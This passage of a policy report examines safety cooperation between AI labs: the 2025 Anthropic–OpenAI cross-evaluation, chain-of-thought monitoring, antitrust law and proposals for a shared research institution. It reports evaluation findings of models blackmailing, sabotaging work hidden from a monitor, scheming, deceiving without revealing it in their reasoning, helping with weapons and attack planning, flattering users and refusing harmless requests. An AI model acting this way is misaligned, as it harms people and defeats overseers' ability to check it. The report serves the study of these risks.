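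The goal closest to open-ended safety research went less well. Anthropic had promised to check its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and to thoroughly test its own arguments that the models are safe. The data check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't caught, so the company stopped running it routinely. Its tests with deliberately misaligned models were less extensive than it had intended. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which targets would be most useful for alignment. A deadline seems to have worked better for engineering tasks with measurable results than for research into whether a model is safe.

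Anthropic set all these goals, did the work and judged the results itself. It has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence.

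## What joint work between labs has achieved

Rival labs and other outsiders can check safety claims that would otherwise rest on a company's own judgement. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. No other pair of frontier labs has published a similar exercise.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

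Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI compared the same six models on its own tests in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

Each lab tested the other's models through the public API, and each relaxed some external filters on its own models that would have blocked the test questions. Neither lab had access to the other's unreleased models or model weights. The labs exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

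Anthropic's largest test used a version of Claude Opus 4, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, to simulate users questioning another AI system in invented situations. The simulations were based on 250 starting instructions and produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the results, in most cases without being given the name of the model being tested.

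OpenAI used several of its existing tests. To look for scheming, it ran each of 13 scenarios designed with the evaluation group Apollo Research 100 times. In one scenario, the model gets a restricted tool by promising a supervisor not to use it, then finds that using it would produce a much better result.

| Tested by | Behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
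| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional company | o3 in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| Anthropic | Sabotage hidden from a monitor | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they handled the tasks better |
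| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the main benchmark |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 answered more and made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; the companies hardly differed |

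Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. Its most worrying results concerned misuse. When a developer's instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning attacks on sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. These tests left out ChatGPT's extra instructions and filters, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could have obtained.

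The results are poor evidence of which lab had the safer models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic had also designed the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, while OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. After reading many of the apparent failures in the jailbreak tests, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap between the Claude models and o3. Both labs warned against exact comparisons.

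The ranking of models changed even between one lab's own tests. When Anthropic ran a second automated auditor 50 times on each model, using short conversations instead of long ones, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. A lab relying on one set of tests could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The exercise offers some evidence on how well findings transfer between labs. Both labs ran existing tests on unfamiliar models with few changes, and OpenAI found the tests generally straightforward to run. The mistakes with tools show that adapting a test still takes work. Neither lab tried the other's training methods or interpretability research, which are probably much harder to transfer.

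The labs shared tests but did not divide any research between them. The exercise worked because each lab had its own evaluation team, with its own ideas about what might go wrong. If a scheme of assigned roles had given evaluation to Anthropic alone, OpenAI would have had no team to evaluate Anthropic's models in return.

### What changed afterwards, and whether the labs repeated it

Neither report attributes a specific change in a model to the other lab's tests. OpenAI points to improvements in GPT-5 on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, but says Anthropic's concerns generally matched its existing priorities. It released GPT-5 in early August 2025, about a month after the testing ended, which left little time to act on the results. Anthropic reports significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. To reduce sycophancy, it also changed the standing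 instructions it gives its models, again without crediting OpenAI.

The clearer benefits were to the tests. Anthropic found ways to improve its tools by using them on another company's models. OpenAI valued scenarios outside its usual programme, such as whistleblowing, and concluded that standard testing software would make later rounds easier. It also thought independent evaluators and government institutes could help with this.

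Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic expected close coordination with other developers to remain "a small part" of the company's safety testing, because it took so much organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people, and the company was already releasing some of its own. Any lab or academic can use a published test without negotiating a contract, although developers may then train their models, deliberately or by accident, to pass it.

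Commercial rivalry also soon hindered joint work. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the dispute did not necessarily rule out another round of tests.

In 2026, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a legally binding agreement for the companies to stress-test each other's AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays a report by The Information. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, states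 only that they came close to a deal.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic are still negotiating a second round of cross-testing. On 22 September, Rai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) that negotiations were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan wrote on an investment site, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), that the deal had fallen through at the contract stage. Neither company has published results from a second round. Even a completed agreement would have given the labs little more access than they had in 2025.

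### A joint paper on written reasoning

Researchers from all three labs co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper published in July 2025. It had about 40 authors, including others from the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the evaluation group METR and several universities. It is about the *chain of thought*, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering.

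"Chain of Thought Monitorability" argues that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers gives developers an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model needs these written steps as a kind of working memory, so a plan to deceive someone may appear in them, where a second system can flag it. The paper warns that this chance may not last. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide its real reasons, and future models might do most of their reasoning in internal numbers that no one can read. The paper asks developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train models.

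This is a shared position on one research problem, and some critics doubted that competing labs could reach one. But it didn't commit any company to a budget or training method, or specify which lab should do which part of the research.

The cross-evaluation that summer showed how competition limits the method. Anthropic couldn't run tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI hides that text from outside developers. When OpenAI introduced the practice in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and publish extracts from it. It found that o3's reasoning was usually explicit when the model planned to lie, whereas Claude Opus 4's often avoided words associated with deception even as the model deceived. A lab responsible for monitoring research would need to see such differences in every company's models,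 but Anthropic couldn't see them in OpenAI's models in 2025.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Alignment Project

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether any has led a company to fix a model.

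The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropists set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models and ways to test them. It is a small example of pooled funding, but the companies don't use it to pool their own research.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million for research into keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. Anthropic was among the first backers, along with Amazon Web Services, Canadian public bodies and several charities. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with £5.6 million. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Google DeepMind has a separate research partnership with the institute.

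In the Alignment Project, a government body chooses the projects, outside scientists do the work, and the labs provide some of the funding. No lab has to give up a line of research, trust a rival's results or reveal an unreleased model, which is probably why the project was easier to set up than assigned roles would be. But its £27 million is very little compared with what the labs spend on computing power, and a grant doesn't by itself give a researcher access to the models that most need study.

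### What competition law allows

Rivals that cooperate in the United States are subject to section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning the parties can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts usually judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

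Felstead applies this distinction to cooperation on AI safety. The table arranges the main cases roughly from the lowest legal risk to the highest.

| Form of cooperation | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing development because a law requires it | None | Complying with the law isn't a private agreement |
| Pausing independently | Low | There is no agreement with a rival |
| Testing each other's models or sharing incident reports | Low | A court would probably weigh the benefits |
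| Sharing research and unreleased models | Low to moderate | The exchange may reveal prices, release dates or product plans |
| Pausing whenever a shared auditor finds that any lab's model has failed | Moderate to high | One lab's failure restricts another's output, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
| Signing a contract to pause together | High | It looks like an agreement to restrict output |
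| Dividing customers or products, or setting minimum prices to pay for safety | High | Courts normally treat both as illegal per se |

Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, so a friendly administration can't remove the whole risk. OpenAI's charter may also create antitrust risk. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing with a safer project, but assisting that project, as the charter promises, would presumably require the rival's consent and might then amount to an agreement to restrict output.

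Assigning labs different safety research roles poses some risk to competition, but less than dividing up customers would. Felstead warns that cooperation could lead labs to specialise in different sectors or capabilities, and that this might look suspicious even without an explicit agreement. His clearest example of a problem is two labs agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. Dividing interpretability and evaluation research between labs would not leave customers with fewer suppliers. But customers care about reliable models, and an agreement to stop researching a subject could reduce competition to improve them.

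Joint research can expose companies to antitrust suits. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls since 1953 to avoid competing to develop them. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. They too had promised to share the results of research that benefited the public. A contract that required each AI lab to lead in one field and publish its results would be easier to defend than one that barred the other labs from that field, especially if it also required every lab to keep up a minimum effort in each field.

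### Proposed legal remedies

The simplest remedy for antitrust risk uses the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 under another name and widened in 1993. Under the act, courts must judge joint research carried out under a contract by the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Partners that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of triple the loss. Felstead thinks joint red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and exchanges of benchmarks would probably qualify already. The act excludes agreements that allocate markets or restrict output, so he suggests an exception for pauses tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.

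His second model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from competition law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier AI models. It would cover assistance as well as information, which might allow closer research partnerships. Federal agencies could still ask a court to stop anti-competitive conduct.

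The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress by replacing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines protected some joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. That threshold would be of little use in an industry with so few frontier labs. Felstead proposes explicit protection for safety research. Labs could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a specific plan before starting it. Neither guidance nor an opinion would prevent a private lawsuit.

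Felstead (2026) repeats these proposals in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, a shorter article for Lawfare, a legal policy site. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models because they feared regulators. Felstead also sees some hope for new guidelines because Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, had opposed withdrawing the old ones.

Ferguson's later comments make that hope look weaker. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical opinion piece, reports that he has publicly described the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors by raising compliance costs. He may well support cooperation between firms in general but distrust these labs.

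The law is probably a smaller obstacle to joint research than to a joint pause. OpenAI and Anthropic completed their tests, and the Forum's members agreed to share information, without any special exemption. Felstead doubts that genuine cooperation on safety would usually be illegal, but argues that legal uncertainty alone can discourage it. Commercial secrecy would also explain why the labs kept unreleased models from each other, and new guidelines wouldn't change that.

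### Proposals and pledges in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the heads of all three labs set out plans for regulating frontier AI. Hassabis's July proposal for an industry-funded standards body would start with voluntary pre-release reviews, which could later become a condition for selling a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan with those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the start, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the IAEA. All three plans concern testing models, and none would divide up safety research.

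Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which plan to create an AI safety standards body, had held several working-group meetings since July, most recently in early September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Altman said the leading labs should set up a standards body even if the government didn't support it. Critics argued in Axios that large companies can afford complicated certification while start-ups struggle, a concern that applies to any body the three labs create for themselves. The labs do not appear to have publicly announced its launch by early December.

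On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the labs, common safety standards, and international coordination on the pace of progress. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, and Hassabis endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic still released two new models between 28 September and 7 October, and OpenAI began launching a new ChatGPT interface worldwide.

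OpenAI has done the most to carry out the pledge on evaluators, through its agreement with Apollo Research and three other outside groups. If both companies keep their word, independent specialists will see much more of each lab than the labs let each other see in 2025. Outside specialists pose less of a commercial threat than a rival lab does, and an agreement with them raises fewer problems under competition law. These are reasons to prefer a shared group of outside evaluators to a plan that depends on rivals inspecting one another.

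### From the White House accord to December

The agreement to slow down soon led to a lawsuit. The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Amodei had acknowledged that coordinating the pace of development could in effect break competition law, and had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety.

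The White House accord of 29 September may give the companies something close to an antitrust waiver. The accord provides for regular meetings between them, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this provision could be the most important part if it works as a waiver. The provision might discourage federal agencies from bringing a case over the meetings, but a voluntary accord can't change the Sherman Act or prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

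AI Central objects that the 308-word accord mostly describes what the companies already do and includes no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The administration has since set several target dates, which its AI task force announced on 3 December when it met the signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to keep its models out of systems they aren't supposed to enter. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the independent board committees the accord asks for should meet to review compliance.

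Each company can meet all these targets on its own, because none requires a lab to test a rival's model, share a research finding or agree on who should study what.

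## What detailed designs for a shared institution show

With a shared institution, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would not have to negotiate over who studies what, but the institution would need advanced AI models to study. The detailed designs differ most in where those models would come from. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European institution that trains its own. Brundage would bring the leading companies and their models into the project. A smaller institute, like the AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, would have to ask the labs for access, and Chatham House has examined the problems this would cause.

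The name "CERN for AI" covers other ideas too. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. They include publicly funded rivals to the commercial labs, an international institute that tests models, plans to secure computing power for Europe, and joint projects to build frontier models. Of these, only the testing institute is mainly about safety.

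### A European laboratory with its own models

The Centre for Future Generations published its blueprint in January 2025, after five months of research. The centre proposes an institution that would improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the start and could eventually advance the most capable AI systems in the world. It presents safety as trustworthiness, arguing that research into reliable systems would also help the economy because hospitals and manufacturers hesitate to adopt AI they can't rely on.

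The research would fall into four areas:

- Foundational programmes would study the inner workings of models, design systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and make their reasoning more reliable.
- Scaling programmes would turn promising methods into large models and assemble data, such as a European collection of anonymised health records.
- Applied programmes would build tools for tasks such as cybersecurity, laboratory work and running a power grid entirely on renewable energy.
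- Hardware programmes would develop efficient chips, and tamper-resistant features that help to verify how people use them.

Safety research makes up most of the foundational work but only a small part of the rest. The centre would reserve at least a quarter of its spending on computing power and staff for foundational programmes, to keep that money from shifting to work with quicker results. A quarter of the full budget would be about €8 billion over three years, more than two hundred times the size of the UK's Alignment Project. The rule resembles OpenAI's lapsed promise to set aside 20 per cent of its computing power. A board separate from management could enforce the European version more easily, but the centre would also earn money from licensing its models, which would create some of the same pressure to put products first.

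The centre would accept many failures. Even if only one programme in ten met its goal, the successes should still justify the whole effort. It would also favour problems that companies and universities are unlikely to take on. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* (2025) gives two examples: getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately, and reducing the risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues had found three papers from the labs on the first subject and none on the second. A shared institution can take on work that no lab wants, which is an advantage over assigning roles to labs.

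### Programme directors and secure teams

The blueprint bases its management on that of ARPA, the American agency for high-risk research now called DARPA. ARPA gives programme directors wide freedom to pursue one ambitious goal each. At the European institution, a director could award grants, set prize challenges and choose partners in universities and companies. Before getting this freedom, a candidate would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to the institution's leaders and independent experts. The plan would have to include costs, measures of success and checkpoints. Programmes would then run for five to seven years, with outside reviews during that time.

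This loose network doesn't suit all the work. Research on cyber defence can also help attackers, and training a large model takes a team that stays together. The blueprint therefore has a second track of in-house teams, modelled on focused research organisations, each working on one technical problem. Management would assign every programme to a lower or upper security tier, and upper-tier programmes would nearly always stay in-house.

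The two tracks also make the politics easier. Many countries could host research programmes or computing sites, while the sensitive work stayed at one central location. ITER tried to satisfy its members by dividing up the parts of one machine, and some of the parts didn't fit. Separate research programmes are easier to spread across countries because most of them don't depend on each other. Systems engineers would coordinate those that do, for example when researchers hesitate to develop an algorithm that needs a new kind of chip, while chip designers wait for proof that anyone wants one.

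ARPA's record includes the forerunner of the internet. European versions of the agency have fewer results so far. The centre concedes that Britain's ARIA, founded in 2023, and Germany's SPRIND, which gained full operating freedom only at the end of that year, are too young to judge by results. A five-year evaluation of SPRIND found that it attracted many ideas and worked faster than traditional funders, which is encouraging about its culture but is little evidence of whether the research succeeded.

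### Who would control it

The Centre for Future Generations proposes an institution controlled by a board with one political representative from each member country. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, whereas CERN gives each state one vote on most matters. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve important decisions about scaling up or releasing models. Five directors would run the institution from day to day and would need the board's permission to add any layer of management above the programme directors.

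Two groups of independent experts would advise the board. One would audit the institution's strategy and publish part of its findings. The other would advise on building and releasing larger models and check that staff followed the safety rules. Companies could offer advice but would have no vote. The founding members would be European countries and Canada. Countries that joined later might get access only to less sensitive work.

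This structure keeps the labs from controlling the institution, but the board would have its own conflict of interest. The same governments would want competitive European models and would also decide whether those models were safe to release. Under the blueprint, the institution would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted firms, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own servers. The centre says that selling access to this last group directly could bring in more than the programmes cost. The institution might therefore make the most money from the models that most needed caution, and the independent experts could only advise.

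### What €30–35 billion would buy

The centre's 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, recommends a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimate that the institution would probably need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five linked campuses, to compete with leading companies by 2026. The EU's existing AI Factories programme allows at most €400 million for computing at each site, enough for about 5,000 of these superchips.

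This is an enormous sum for public science, equal to roughly 25 years of member states' contributions to CERN at the 2026 rate, but a modest one for the technology industry. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the institution's three-year budget, and the largest companies have increased their spending since. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that the computing cluster for each new generation of frontier models would cost about ten times as much as the last. If he is right, €25 billion would keep the institution at the frontier for one generation at most.

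The centre answers that the richest developer need not win. Its blueprint cites the rapid progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, as a sign that new methods can make up for a smaller budget. But the centre's later *Response* points out that even DeepSeek's efficiency gains required infrastructure worth billions, comparable to that of Western labs. The blueprint also puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the institution would soon have to replace its main equipment.

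The budget is too small to keep a lab at the frontier for long, but it would be very generous for safety research alone. Most of the money would pay for computers to train the institution's own models, because it would have no right to study anyone else's models. If the labs had to open their models to it, a much smaller sum might produce more safety research.

### The legal form, and what the EU has started

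The blueprint proposes a Joint Undertaking, a separate legal body in which the EU, countries and companies can share the cost of research. Its legal basis would be Article 187 of the TFEU, one of the EU's two main treaties. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that the centre commissioned, compared six existing institutions and judged this form the best fit. A Joint Undertaking can sell products, admit countries outside the EU and pay competitive salaries. It is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, the one for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation like CERN would probably take years.

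Hiring could take longer. EU auditors reported that EuroHPC missed its recruitment target in 2023, hiring only 21 more people for a total of 36. The centre traces EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance and warns against copying the restrictive employment rules EuroHPC chose for itself. Even with better rules, the new institution would have to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for researchers, which EuroHPC did not have to do.

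RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the closest thing to the blueprint that the EU has started. The European Commission announced it in 2025 and launched a pilot that November with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Commission also earmarked €600 million to give scientists more computing power. RAISE mainly pools resources for scientists to develop and use AI. A separate Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025, is meant to bring together European developers of advanced models. The EU does not appear to have committed anything close to the blueprint's budget, and the RAISE pilot's funding is less than 0.5 per cent of it.

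The Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE to become the research hub of a CERN for AI. It recommends making RAISE independent of the Commission, concentrating its best researchers in one place, and giving it priority access to the public share of computing power at the EU's planned AI gigafactories. RAISE could begin sooner by renting computers. The centre proposes that RAISE spend heavily on trustworthiness at first, then shift most of its work to applications as that problem becomes easier. That order makes sense only if researchers can largely solve the problem of trustworthiness, and so far each more capable generation of models has raised new difficulties.

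### Brundage's merger of companies and states

Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a joint project is that nobody has a detailed plan that answers doubts about whether it could work, and in particular whether it would suit companies and governments. His own sketch has four steps:

1. Companies and countries build chips and data centres secure enough to keep even the most capable states from stealing a model.
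2. They pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for building more powerful systems.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They share the benefits around the world, for example by giving people access to weaker versions.

Security and safety come first because a joint project would combine everyone's best methods, and leaking or misjudging them would be dangerous. Brundage also wants the project to be far ahead of any competitor so that it could slow down when a safety problem needed more time, which three labs of similar strength can't easily do.

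Most of the safety research falls under the second step. The companies would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, run large numbers of automated safety researchers, and merge their safety policies. Outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable models on site or through specially designed interfaces. The labs have already done some of this as separate companies. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025, and Anthropic has automated part of its research. The second step could therefore go much further without a merger.

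Brundage suggests starting with small commitments. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might raise its share to 3 per cent. The companies could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have joined. No company would have to take a large commercial risk at once. Companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, to win government business, for prestige, or because they thought it was right. The companies would probably need special permission under competition law.

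Brundage's sketch leaves out how companies would own and sell what they developed together, which may be the first thing their investors would ask. He would consider dividing up knowledge of the project's methods to limit the damage from any one leak or defection, but researchers who see only part of a system are less able to check one another's work. He acknowledges that this might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

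A single dominant project would also concentrate power, so Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading control over it. The public would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk is acceptable, and the highest-stakes decisions would need wide approval. People chosen at random might make some decisions, so that a member with its own secret project couldn't use its vote to slow everyone else down.

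The European experience casts some doubt on Brundage's view that the main thing missing is a plan. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint specified a budget, a board and a legal form, but the EU has started only a small programme. This is a weak test, since the blueprint is recent and gives the leading American labs no reason to take part. According to a comment in *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, the obstacle is that countries and companies have yet to accept the idea, whatever the details. The comment concerns MAGIC, a proposal to put high-risk AI research in one secure institution and ban anyone else from training models above a set amount of computing power. The ban would give the labs a strong reason to join, but governments would first have to agree on it.

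### An allied project and three other institutions

Belfield describes four institutions that could support one another. National regulators would require risk assessments before large training runs. An International AI Agency would make national rules consistent and monitor them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together. Access to chips would be the main incentive to take part in all four.

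He then ranks the allied project against a private and a purely national one on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its controllers to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

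Belfield ranks the allied project first on five properties, but these rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them. Adding up the ranks would be misleading, because a project has to start before it can have any of the other virtues. His case also assumes that progress will keep requiring ever more computing power, and he says the case would be much weaker if that changed.

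Belfield considers the F-35 fighter aircraft a closer comparison than CERN, because frontier AI has so much military value. The United States leads the F-35 programme, allies share the costs, and those that pay more get better access. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Because of AI's military value, Belfield also rejects a joint project with China, whereas Brundage hopes that China would eventually take part. Belfield would start with a pilot and use its results to guide further investment before the remaining projects joined. CERN also started small, but its founders did not have to persuade successful companies to give up their own machines.

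### An institute without its own frontier models

An institute that did only safety research would be cheaper and less threatening to the labs, but it would depend on them. Chatham House expects that it wouldn't control the most capable models and would rely on information that companies prefer to keep secret. Even when a lab published a safety finding, outsiders would learn about it late. Working behind the frontier could put off good researchers, and those who left a lab to join would lose daily contact with the newest systems.

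The law could reduce this dependence. Chatham House notes that aerospace companies must share information to meet safety requirements. A similar duty for AI labs would give an institute access without a separate negotiation for each model. Labs have begun to let in outside evaluators, but can still largely set the terms. Neither arrangement fully removes the delay, because the people training a model will usually notice a problem before anyone else.

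An institute that depends on the labs might also come under their influence. Chatham House suggests that CERN's governance offers some protection, since each member state sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for national science, and no country can dominate. Such a council would be less effective against a company that could withhold the AI systems the institute studies, a power no supplier has over CERN's accelerators.

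Some practical problems look more manageable. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, but an AI institute could start with a few computers and add more gradually. It could also begin with products that don't require the newest models, such as common tests, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful bias. Chatham House warns, though, that some risks appear only once people use a system, and that technical research could distract governments from regulating companies.

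### Whether inspectors should come first

Some critics would set up an inspection agency before a CERN for AI. They argue that the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI is a new lab two or three generations behind the frontier, which would do little for safety. A more useful version would need a pause in development and a merger of the leading labs, and the labs' chief executives seem unlikely to accept either. These critics think AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will. They therefore want governments to agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may build or let its models do, and then create a body like the IAEA to verify compliance.

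The budget figures fit the prediction that a shared lab would lag behind the frontier, although nobody has measured how far behind it would be. A lag matters less for some kinds of research than others. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, automated researchers found fixes on small models that also worked on models several times larger. A lagging lab could do this kind of work, but it would struggle to discover a danger that appears only in the newest systems.

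The nuclear precedent doesn't settle whether an institution or the limits it checks should come first. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limits it now verifies. However, its inspectors can measure and account for nuclear material. AI inspectors could count chips and check for unusually large training runs, but they couldn't yet reliably tell whether a model was hiding a dangerous ability. Enforcing a red line on hidden abilities would first require a good deal of research.

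Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, prefers the reverse order, with research before regulation, and criticises a US Senate roadmap for emphasising regulation in support of innovation over investment in research on AI risk. Belfield's agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI while also monitoring compliance, at first by testing frontier models and later by inspecting data centres as well. Combining the two seems more sensible than a strict sequence, because governments can inspect what they already know how to measure while researchers work on the rest.

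### Work for a neutral host and work for the labs

The designs suggest dividing safety research between the labs and a neutral host more than dividing it among the labs. The table sorts the main tasks by the access they need and by who could do them without a conflict of interest.

| Task | Where it belongs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing different companies' models | Neutral host | A lab would be judging its competitors |
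| Keeping some test questions secret from developers | Neutral host | Developers could train their models to pass |
| Setting acceptable levels of risk | Governments, with advice from the host | The public bears much of the risk |
| Research that no lab wants | Neutral host | It brings the labs little commercial return |
| Developing new interpretability methods | Either | Older or openly available models are often enough |
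| Studying the internals of unreleased models | Inside the lab, with visiting researchers | The weights are too sensitive to copy |
| Changing how a frontier model learns | Inside the lab | It requires the training data and systems |
| Monitoring and containing models in internal use | Inside the lab, with outside checks | Staff must be able to stop a model at once |

A host with these tasks would resemble the AI Safety Project much more than the European blueprint. It would need expert staff, secure rooms and enough computing power to run and examine models, but it wouldn't need to train a new frontier model every year. Its researchers could spend part of their time inside the labs, which would help reduce the delays that worry Chatham House.

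The labs would keep the work closest to their own models, and they can't divide most of that among themselves. OpenAI can't have Anthropic monitor its agents, for example, because Anthropic would need constant access to a competitor's systems. Role assignment would then apply mainly to new methods, such as interpretability tools, that labs can develop on one model and adapt to another. The host could pay for some of that work and check whether one lab's method works on another lab's models.

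That check would require access to several companies' models on equal terms. Without a legal right to that access, the host would often have to rely on public interfaces, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, and so couldn't study the models' internals.
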